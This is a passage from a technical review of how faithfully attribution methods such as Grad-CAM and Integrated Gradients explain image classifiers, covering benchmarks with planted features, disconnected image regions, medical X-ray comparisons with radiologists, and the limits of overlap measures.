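He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, concluded that the complexity of the data matters more than the complexity of the network. They used three tests based on trends, each of which measures the correlation between what the network does and what the maps show. In the first, they trained a network to assign a certain class to any image with a white square in the corner, and saved copies of the network during training. As the network learns this rule, a faithful map should place more of its top pixels in the square. The second test adds the square to an image bit by bit. The third checks whether the maps change most when the network's training error changes most.

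On a ResNet-18, the average correlation for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.82 with handwritten digits to 0.62 with CIFAR-10 photographs. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, plain gradients did better, while two methods that approximate the network with a simpler model did worst.

To examine the effect of network complexity, He et al. compared MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. These networks have 2.3 to 23.5 million weights. Integrated Gradients, its SmoothGrad-Squared version and a method that covers parts of the image performed well on all four. Grad-CAM was not among the ten methods tested.

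This conflicts with Hesse and colleagues less than it seems to. The largest network was a ResNet-50, and all four were between 94.5% and 95.2% accurate, so a trade-off with accuracy would hardly have shown up. Ordering the networks by number of weights also differs from ordering them by depth, since DenseNet-121 has the second-fewest weights but the most layers. A correlation between trends is also a lenient standard. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 while the map covers 10, 20 and 30% of the square, the correlation is perfect even though the map misses most of the square.

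*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that, on two collections of reviews, almost all attribution methods failed more often as the number of layers in a text classifier increased. The test removed the word with the largest score, positive or negative, and checked whether the network's confidence changed in the direction the sign implied. An explanation failed if, for example, removing a word with a high positive score raised the confidence.

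Liu and colleagues varied the number of layers within the same designs, so their study tests depth more directly than the comparison of four different networks. They plotted the increase but didn't give numbers for each depth. Their methods included Integrated Gradients and gradient times input but not Grad-CAM, and their networks processed text rather than images.

### Newer networks

Studies from 2026 cover more recent designs, but mostly compare architectures rather than sizes. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 existing methods on ten networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. It measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, by counting how often the highest-scoring point of a map lay on the labelled object. For methods based on gradients or on altering the image, this share varied by up to 0.3 between networks.

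*HiLRP* also reports that a common measure of faithfulness, the correlation between a region's attribution and the effect of removing it, was close to zero for every method. The paper's explanation is that the networks tolerate missing regions so well that removing an important one hardly changes the logit. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) likewise found that this measure could not distinguish good methods from bad ones. If newer networks tolerate missing regions better, low scores on removal tests are weaker evidence against their attribution maps.

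In the same benchmark, methods that did well on convolutional networks did not necessarily do well on vision transformers. Grad-CAM maps stayed on the object for the convolutional network and several kinds of transformer, but scattered into the background for EfficientViT, which uses a simplified form of attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* still describes Grad-CAM as a generally reliable default for other vision transformers that takes little compute. These failures depend on how a network combines information from different parts of the image, not simply on its size.

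Some comparisons change both the network and the attribution method. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.211, less than half that of either family of convolutional networks. But its maps came from attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, while the convolutional networks' maps came from Grad-CAM. The difference could be due to the network, the method or the way each network reacts to deleted pixels.

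Agreement between networks is also a poor test of whether their maps are accurate. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps from VGG networks differed systematically from those of other designs. The networks could be using different information, or some of the maps could be wrong.

No study seems to have measured IDSDS on ConvNeXt networks of increasing size. Such a study would keep the design constant, fine-tune each network on images with missing patches, and compare the scores at every size to measure the effect of depth.

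## Experiments in which the correct attribution is known

In randomization and removal tests, researchers infer which pixels mattered from how a network responds to altered weights or damaged images. They can also fix the answer in advance by building images in which only certain features predict the label, or a network in which certain image regions can't affect the output. They then check whether the map matches. The VGG-16 with a blind zone was one such experiment. Other experiments cover more methods and also test whether a map highlights features the network has to use.

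### Features that matter to one network but not to another

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects onto photographs of scenes. Ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, each appeared in ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This gave 100,000 images with two labels each. One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene, and the researchers checked that each relied on the right part of the image:

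| Accuracy | Complete image | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. A correct map should give the pasted object a high score for the object network and a low one for the scene network. Yang and Kim rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, averaged the scores on the object, and subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. Using the difference keeps a method from doing well merely by giving everything a low score. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of all the attribution maps, while guided backpropagation tended to give similar scores for both networks.

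In a finer version of the test, they pasted dogs into every image of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the network used the dog as a clue, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had a dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance. The other attribution maps changed much less, and the dog's edges stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps throughout.

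Yang and Kim also tested whether attribution methods highlight features that don't matter to the network. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. For most methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, adding the dog still noticeably raised the attribution scores in its region in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did better.

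This last test has two weaknesses. First, a map that never changed would pass it perfectly, so a good result means little unless the method also does well in the comparison between networks. Plain gradients, for example, did well here but poorly in that comparison. Second, the network may respond to parts of a dog even if the whole dog leaves the logits unchanged. The head might add 5 to a logit while the body subtracts 5. A map of positive contributions, which Yang and Kim used, would then be right to highlight the head.

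### Regions that cannot affect the output

Cutting connections inside the network removes this doubt. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each photograph its own classifier, with no connections to the other three. A map for the class of the top left photograph should then stay inside that photograph. They measured the share of the positive attribution $A^+$ that fell there:

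$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{correct photograph}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{whole grid}} A^+(p)}$$

The bottom right photograph always belonged to the same class as the top left one, to detect methods that highlight a kind of object wherever it appears. A uniform map scores 0.25, and a map that divides its attribution evenly between these two photographs scores 0.5. In 2,000 maps per method for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs.

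As in the blind zone, the error occurs because Grad-CAM applies the average gradient even to photographs whose own gradients are zero. Grad-CAM normally avoids this error at the last layer of ResNet-18, but not when global average pooling is replaced with a separate classifier for each photograph. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored almost perfectly, simply because the disconnected pixels have zero gradients. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show whether the scores inside the correct photograph are right.

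Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary, fully connected networks. With four photographs of different classes, Grad-CAM concentrated on the correct one, while the gradient maps traced back to the pixels were almost as likely to highlight the others. But Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is a much easier task. When Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were computed at that layer too, both located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM did poorly. Much of its advantage over these methods therefore comes from the layer where people usually apply it, not from its formula.

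On VGG-11, Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input pixels also overtook Grad-CAM at locating the correct photograph when they were heavily smoothed, with a filter 257 pixels wide on images 448 pixels wide. Smoothing raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

Blurring helped gradient times input on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which centres a layer's values on zero and so makes the signs of the contributions almost random. A VGG-11 with batch normalization behaved like the ResNet-18, which supports this explanation.

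In the fully connected version, however, the correct attribution is not certain. If two photographs in the grid show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other's breed, so a map that highlights both could be correct.

### Features the network has to use

Tests with disconnected regions can show that a map credits the wrong place, but not whether it misses something important. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested for such omissions using images in which only one planted feature predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned new labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding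 noise to a stripe or printing a small watermark. A network can do much better than 50% on new images only if it uses the alteration.

Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these, the researchers calculated the share of a map's total score that fell within the region $R$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

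They expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five methods reached it consistently. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would have scored about 40%. The other four methods were Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered images. Since ResNet-34 has global average pooling, Grad-CAM's errors here did not come from averaging gradients.

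A target of 100% is probably too strict. High accuracy proves that the alteration decides the class, but not that other pixels have no effect on the logit. Suppose the alteration adds 5 to the logit or subtracts 5 from it, and each of 100 background pixels, with values between −1 and 1, has a weight of 0.04. The background pixels can change the logit by at most 4 in total, so they never change the predicted class. But their gradients add up to 4, so a perfectly accurate gradient map would give the alteration only 5/9, or 56%, of the total attribution.

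This objection doesn't explain the other results. As a network gets more accurate during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share should rise. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend for other combinations was weak or noisy. Making the alterations more visible, for instance by enlarging the watermark's text, also raised the share consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Zhou and colleagues found even this exception worrying, because people most need maps for features they would not notice themselves.

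Zhou and colleagues also found that maps generally showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can use absence as evidence, because an image without a watermark must have a negative label, so they counted attribution to the watermark's region as correct even in unmarked images. They suggested that the network defaults to the negative class unless it detects a watermark, which leaves little for a map to highlight in unmarked images.

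### Parts with a measured importance

In these experiments a feature is either important or not, but an attribution map also ranks features by importance. Before developing IDSDS, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a set of computer-drawn birds, to test such rankings. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can redraw any bird without one of its parts, and the resulting drop in the logit measures that part's importance. Half of the training images had parts randomly removed, so birds with missing parts are familiar inputs.

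The table shows two of their tests. The first column of results gives the rank correlation, converted here from a scale of 0 to 1, between a map's scores for the five parts and the measured drops. The last column shows how well maps distinguish between classes. Hesse and colleagues picked two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether each pair scored higher in the map for the species that shared it. Guessing would give 50%.

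| Method | Network | Correlation with the effect of removal | Correct parts for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 78% |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG-16 | 0.34 | 92% |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 98% |
| Gradient times input | VGG-16 | 0.10 | 69% |
| Gradient times input | ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 80% |
| BagNet's built-in map | BagNet | 0.52 | 99% |

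Most maps were much better at finding the parts that belong to a class than at ranking those parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues considered ranking a weakness of every method they examined.

Grad-CAM did far better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although averaging gradients can cause errors only in VGG-16. The simpler network also had better maps in IDSDS. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.4. Hesse and colleagues retrained both networks and found that the correlations for Integrated Gradients changed by less than 0.05, but they did not repeat this check for Grad-CAM.

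The measured importance is an approximation, because it treats each part separately. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts exist, so two or three parts may be enough to identify a bird. As with IDSDS, some of the low correlations may therefore come from redundancy in the images rather than errors in the maps.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

A map that ranks features imperfectly can still expose a shortcut. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim, 2020) studied this use, dividing faults into those in the training data, in the model, and in the images it receives after training. Some attribution methods could reveal that a network relied on the background, but the researchers already knew about this shortcut. A person could not rely on the maps to recognize an image unlike the training data, because in some settings its map looked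 much the same as the map from a network trained on such images.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then examined what happens when the user doesn't know the shortcut. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each experiment they planted a signal (a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in all training images of one class.

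To confirm that a network used the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the planted class, they counted the network as faulty. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal. They then compared maps from the two networks in three situations:

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map find a known shortcut? | Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map showing only the signal | Works for tags and stripes, less well for blur |
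| Would the map alert someone who doesn't know the shortcut? | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal | No conclusive detection |
| Does the map raise false alarms? | Faulty and normal networks' maps of an image with the signal | Maps can wrongly suggest that the normal network uses the signal |

The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, so it is not direct evidence about Grad-CAM. It measured similarity with SSIM, which can be misleading for noisy maps.

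The maps may have been correct even when they failed to reveal unknown shortcuts. If an X-ray has no tag, a faulty network may base its prediction on the bones, as a normal network would, and a faithful map should then look normal. The shortcut appears only if someone happens to inspect an image with a tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to test a suspicion by computing maps of images that contain the suspected signal, for the class that the signal predicts. This can confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't help users who have no particular signal in mind.

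Blur is also difficult because a highlighted background does not show whether the network is responding to the blur, the colour or an object, even though the researchers could mark exactly which pixels they had blurred. Some real shortcuts have no location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a heat map has no obvious way to display.

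*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that can be compared across types of explanation. However, a user who has only the faulty network can't compare its maps with those from a normal network, even if the two differ measurably.

### A mark that is no longer there

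A small experiment in a recent textbook seems more encouraging for Grad-CAM. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), which was written largely by an AI model, describes a small convolutional network trained to distinguish cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images of each. A second network was trained on the same images, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every automobile image. The table shows how often the highest point of each map fell inside that square, which covers about 2.4% of the image.

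| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Plain gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mark | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Without the mark | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Automobiles marked | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Automobiles marked | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracies confirm that the second network relied on the mark, and both methods revealed this on almost every marked image. The figures for clean images are harder to interpret. Birchfield regards Grad-CAM's 92% as a success, because the map reveals the network's dependence on the corner even when the mark is absent, and concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector on clean images. An engineer who saw the peak in the same corner in nine out of ten images would have a reason to investigate.

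But a map is supposed to explain the decision for a particular image, and in a clean image the corner contains only a few ordinary pixels. If those pixels contributed nothing to the decision, Grad-CAM highlighted an irrelevant region 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients, which would reverse the ranking of the two methods.

Zhou and colleagues' point about absence complicates both readings. Every automobile in training had the mark, so an empty corner was perfect evidence for a cat. A map for "cat" could therefore be right to highlight the empty corner, but a Grad-CAM map for "automobile" would be wrong to, because Grad-CAM is meant to display only evidence in favour of the class. Birchfield's percentages combine the two classes.

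Even for "cat", the correct map depends on how the network represents the missing mark. Suppose the logit for "automobile" is $6m - 3$, where $m$ is 1 with the mark and 0 without it. A clean image gets a logit of −3, which counts as "cat". That score comes entirely from the bias, so a map that divides the score among the pixels should not highlight the corner. But the gradient with respect to $m$ is still 6, and adding a mark would change the answer, so a map of local sensitivity should highlight the corner. If another network made the same predictions by responding directly to ordinary pixels in the corner, both kinds of map should highlight it.

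A further experiment could distinguish these cases by replacing the corner of each clean image with an unmarked corner from another photograph and recording the change in the logit, separately for cats and automobiles. If the logit hardly changed, the ordinary pixels in the corner were not evidence, and the 92% could count as a warning about the network but not as an accurate account of its decisions.

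The result is compatible with that of Adebayo and colleagues, who found no reliable warning in maps of images without the signal. They did not test Grad-CAM, and most of their tasks had more than two classes. A missing mark identifies the class when there are only two, but their hand X-rays fell into five age groups, so a missing tag ruled out only one of them.

### Whether networks use planted features as intended

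All these experiments depend on knowing what the network uses, which may not be what the researchers intended. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues used images of dogs and birds in which each animal had its own kind of background. They assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background, because the network was accurate when given the background alone. Zhou and colleagues re-examined this experiment and found that a network trained on these images was also accurate when given the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been correct. Cutting out the animal doesn't solve the problem, since the hole in the background still has the animal's shape.

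They had a similar objection to Yang and Kim's checks. A network that fails on an object against plain grey may have ignored the object during training, or the image may be too unusual for it to handle.

Random labels avoid this uncertainty, but they produce an unnatural task in which the planted feature is the only useful one, whereas real shortcuts compete with real evidence. To approximate this competition, Zhou and colleagues let the new labels agree with the bird species more often, from 50% up to 100% of the time. The correct division of credit is then uncertain, but Shapley values set a lower limit on the altered region's share. If the labels agree 80% of the time and the network is almost perfectly accurate, that region should get at least 70% of the credit. Many of the maps gave it less. With watermarks, SHAP behaved roughly as expected, but plain gradients did so only for images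 that contained the watermark.

Planted features are also simpler than most natural ones. A white square or a printed tag has sharp edges and a fixed location, and a removable beak is a separate object. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, but they don't claim that passing means a method will give correct maps for natural photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds and backgrounds and found that their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the added detail. This makes the simplicity of the drawings less of a concern, but the results may still not hold for tasks in which the important features have no clear boundaries. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that current tests may not transfer to real use, and proposes a shared collection of misleading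 datasets and faulty models.

Planted features can still help test whether an attribution method would detect a specific problem in a specific network. Zhou and colleagues recommend running such a test before interpreting the real model. For example, a hospital concerned about tags on its X-rays could train a copy of its network on images where only a tag predicts the diagnosis, then check whether the method highlights the tag. If it doesn't, its failure to highlight tags in the real network's maps is no evidence that the real network ignores them.

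## Expert judgement as the standard for a good map

Ordinary photographs and medical scans have no planted feature of known importance, so researchers often judge attribution maps by what an expert would highlight. Even before anyone uses a map, experts draw the regions that researchers score maps against, and analysts choose a method and its settings partly by which maps look right.

Sometimes the judgement consists only of looking at the maps. *Deep learning in rare disease. Detection of tubers in tuberous sclerosis complex* (2020) presents Grad-CAM and gradient maps for 436 brain images and concludes that the network "was focusing on tubers", the lesions typical of the disease. That may be true, but a method that highlights any conspicuous structure could produce many of the same maps.

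*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) reports a more systematic, blinded check in which a radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet that processes whole scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper presents this as a point in favour of its own transformer. But a poor rating could mean that Grad-CAM misrepresented the ResNet or that the ResNet relied on something other than the lesion.

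### Two measures of overlap

Benchmarks replace the general impression with a number. An expert outlines the lesion, and a program turns the map into a mask by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. If $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $G$ the set inside the outline, the intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The hit rate is more lenient. A map counts as a hit if its single highest point lies inside the outline, and the hit rate is the share of hits among all images. Suppose an outline covers four cells of a grid:

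| Cells in the mask | Of these, inside the outline | IoU | Highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Inside (hit) |
| 12 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 | Inside (hit) |
| 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Outside (miss) |

The second map covers the whole lesion but has a low IoU because it extends far beyond it. The third has a much higher IoU, but a doctor who looked only at its brightest point would miss the lesion.

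### Grad-CAM compared with radiologists

Heat maps could help physicians see whether a network relies on the same areas as they do, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The article describes a 2022 benchmark, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, of seven methods on networks that detect several findings in chest X-rays. The team ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the other four methods on DenseNet-121 only. For each finding, they averaged the maps from the ten best saved versions of the network.

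The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and implanted devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two was the human benchmark for the maps.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it still fell well short of the radiologists:

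| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall (95% confidence interval) | 24.0% (18.2 to 29.6) | 29.4% (23.1 to 35.5) |
| Findings with a significantly lower score | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings with a significantly higher score | 2 of 10 | None |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the widest gap | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. A radiologist who inspected the maps noticed that Grad-CAM often merged separate areas into one large blob and ignored clear anatomical boundaries. In a simple regression, the predicted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. Saporta's team suspected that the coarse grid was responsible, since the software enlarges a map of 14 by 14 cells to fit an X-ray about 2,000 pixels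 wide. Each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels wide, which is too large to trace a thin tube.

Averaging the gradients is unlikely to have caused the shortfall, because DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the coarse grid, from cells that depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, or from the network's use of evidence outside the outlines.

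Implanted devices are the most puzzling case. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the probability that it ranks a random image with a device above one without). But the highest point of the map fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 90%. The network may have recognized patients with devices by other signs, or it may have used the device itself while the map highlighted the wrong place.

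The human benchmark is also imperfect. The radiologists agreed most closely on enlarged hearts, and even there their IoU was only 0.72. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. Its maps matched the first two radiologists' outlines better than the other three radiologists' outlines did. But doctors vary in how they draw the edges of a diffuse area, so this doesn't mean that Grad-CAM found the condition more accurately than a doctor could. It had no significant advantage in hit rate for any finding.

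Saporta's team also found that maps overlapped more with the outlines when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggested that maps might be safer to use for confident positive predictions. But part of this correlation is automatic, because the program blanked the map when the network's probability was below a threshold, which reduced the map's IoU to zero. Among images where the network had detected the finding, confidence was related to the hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

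### An average outline that ignores the image

Comparing attribution maps with a low standard is just as informative as comparing them with the high standard of a radiologist. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test image. This average shows where the disease usually appears, but contains no information about the network or the individual patient.

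They compared it with eight attribution methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung), and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. The maps came from Inception v3, which did better than DenseNet-121 in the pneumothorax test. To set an upper standard, they trained a U-Net to draw the pneumothorax outlines and a RetinaNet to draw the pneumonia boxes.

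Their score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. Precision is the share of the mask that lies inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the mask covers. Both change as the threshold falls and the mask grows. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of the image inside the outline, which is very small for a thin pocket of air.

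| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of an image, was the only method that significantly outperformed the average outline. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average outline for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

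Arun and colleagues also randomized the weights of Inception v3, as in the 2018 sanity checks. A method passed if its map from the randomized network was less similar to the original map than maps from the trained network usually were to each other. Grad-CAM passed on both sets of X-rays. XRAI, which had agreed best with the experts, failed on both, so it was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned.

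Guided backpropagation also passed on both sets, although it had clearly failed in 2018. The different pass mark may explain this. Chest X-rays look very similar, so their guided backpropagation maps probably do too, and a random network's map can fall below that level of similarity without changing much. Plain gradients, which passed in 2018, failed on the pneumothorax images.

The third test was repeatability. Arun and colleagues trained Inception v3 twice and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-ray using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. On the pneumothorax images, the average SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two separately trained U-Nets. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5, the minimum the researchers had set. On the pneumonia images, it exceeded this minimum both between the two Inception v3 networks and between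 Inception v3 and DenseNet-121.

Low repeatability can reasonably confuse a doctor who sees a different map after every software update, but it does not prove that a map is wrong, because the two networks may use different evidence. Arun and colleagues acknowledged that explanations need not agree across networks. The comparison with U-Nets is also uneven, because both U-Nets learned to reproduce the same kind of outline, while the classification networks could use anything that predicted the label.

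### Why overlap can't measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, because the outline shows where the object is, while the explanation should show what the network used. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks or boats by the water, a correct map highlights the tracks or the water and gets a low score. Using IoU assumes that the network relies on the object, which is what the map is supposed to check.

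The hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray shows how misleading the scores can be. Compare a faithful map with one that always highlights the lesion, whatever the network does:

| | Faithful map | Map that always highlights the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the lesion | High overlap | High overlap |
| Network relies on the mark | No overlap | High overlap |

The false map never scores worse than the faithful one, and it scores much better when the network is flawed, which is when a user most needs a warning. The average outline used by Arun and colleagues is close to such a false map. It contains no information about the network, yet it outscored most of the attribution methods.

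Saporta's team recognized this problem in their own results. A low overlap can mean that the map correctly reveals a flawed network, that it misrepresents a sound one, or that both the network and the map are flawed. The team said that their benchmark could not distinguish between these cases. They considered a bad map of a sound network the most dangerous, because users might reject a good network over it. A high overlap is no easier to interpret, because an inaccurate map can hide a network's flaws.

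Experts may also leave useful evidence outside their outlines. A chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, since doctors insert such tubes to drain the air, but Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the outline. Low lung volumes and signs of a portable X-ray machine suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely, but a doctor would not outline either as pneumonia. A map can score lower for highlighting any of these signs, even if the network uses them.

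Draelos and Carin go further and claim that only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful. Experiments with a known answer can at least show that a method is unfaithful, as the network with a blind zone did for Grad-CAM. Overlap can also be a fair test when researchers know that a network depends on a particular region, as in some of the experiments with planted features. An expert's outline on an ordinary scan doesn't establish which region the network depends on.

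### The less accurate map won

Draelos and Carin illustrated the problem with their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, for which HiResCAM's scores are provably exact and Grad-CAM's are not. They compared both methods' maps with object outlines in 1,449 photographs, using the most favourable threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM still had the higher average IoU, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant.

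They then asked online workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs, all from the ResNet variant. The workers didn't know which method had produced which map. Five workers answered each question, including which map was more focused on the object. Grad-CAM did better in 18 of the 20 classes. The table shows the share of answers that favored each method for five of the classes. In the remaining answers, workers judged the two maps similar.

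| Class | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, HiResCAM | Grad-CAM more focused | HiResCAM more focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3% | 28.3% | 80% | 13% |
| Person | 29.4% | 23.5% | 65% | 22% |
| Airplane | 36.0% | 36.0% | 60% | 14% |
| Train | 41.5% | 43.0% | 62% | 16% |
| Bus | 48.3% | 45.6% | 38% | 47% |

The workers' impressions did not always match the measured overlap. They clearly preferred Grad-CAM for airplanes, where the two methods had the same IoU, and for trains, where HiResCAM's was slightly higher. For buses it was the other way round. The percentages for single classes are rough because the 250 combinations were spread over 20 classes, while the IoU figures cover all the test images. Still, people seem to respond to something besides overlap. It may be the shape of the highlighted area, since the workers also judged the Grad-CAM maps smoother and rounder for every class.

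Neither overlap nor the workers' preferences would have led a researcher to the more accurate method.

### When location is what matters

The objection applies to overlap as a measure of faithfulness, but many people use the maps for other purposes. Saporta's team report that many large vendors of chest X-ray software display the location of a suspected disease, and that hospitals also use heat maps for quality control and to annotate images. A doctor who follows a map to the wrong part of the lung may miss the disease, whether the network or the attribution method caused the error. For these uses, the right test scores the network and the map together against an expert's outline, and Grad-CAM's low scores for lung lesions are direct evidence of a problem with the product.

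Attribution maps are attractive for this purpose because the classification network needs only labels for whole images, which are much cheaper to collect than outlines by radiologists. Draelos and Carin also accept this use. They advise against Grad-CAM as an explanation but suggest it may be the better choice for finding whole objects. If outlines are available, however, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease directly. In their tests, U-Net and RetinaNet outperformed every attribution map.

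If a map is known to be faithful, overlap can also help evaluate the network. Draelos and Carin took HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that their networks relied partly on backgrounds and related objects. This is plausible, but the coarse grid also lowers the scores of thin objects such as bicycles, which had an IoU of 15.7% on the ResNet variant.

### How much the settings can change a map

An analyst has to choose how to make a map before anyone can score it. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much such choices matter in *SAM*. They applied seven attribution methods to 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and versions of both networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the image. They then varied one setting at a time.

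The clearest example is a method that slides a grey or black patch across the image and records how far the network's output falls. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball on a black background and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. With a 19-pixel ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. With an 84-pixel ball, patches of up to 29 pixels left the map blank because they hid too little of the ball to affect the output. An analyst therefore can't tell which patch size to use without knowing the size of the important feature.

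Changing the patch by a single pixel hardly altered the maps of ordinary photographs, but it changed how well they located the object, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the average score. LIME hides random parts of the image, so even a new random seed could change its map. Changing the number of parts caused about 130 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing the seed.

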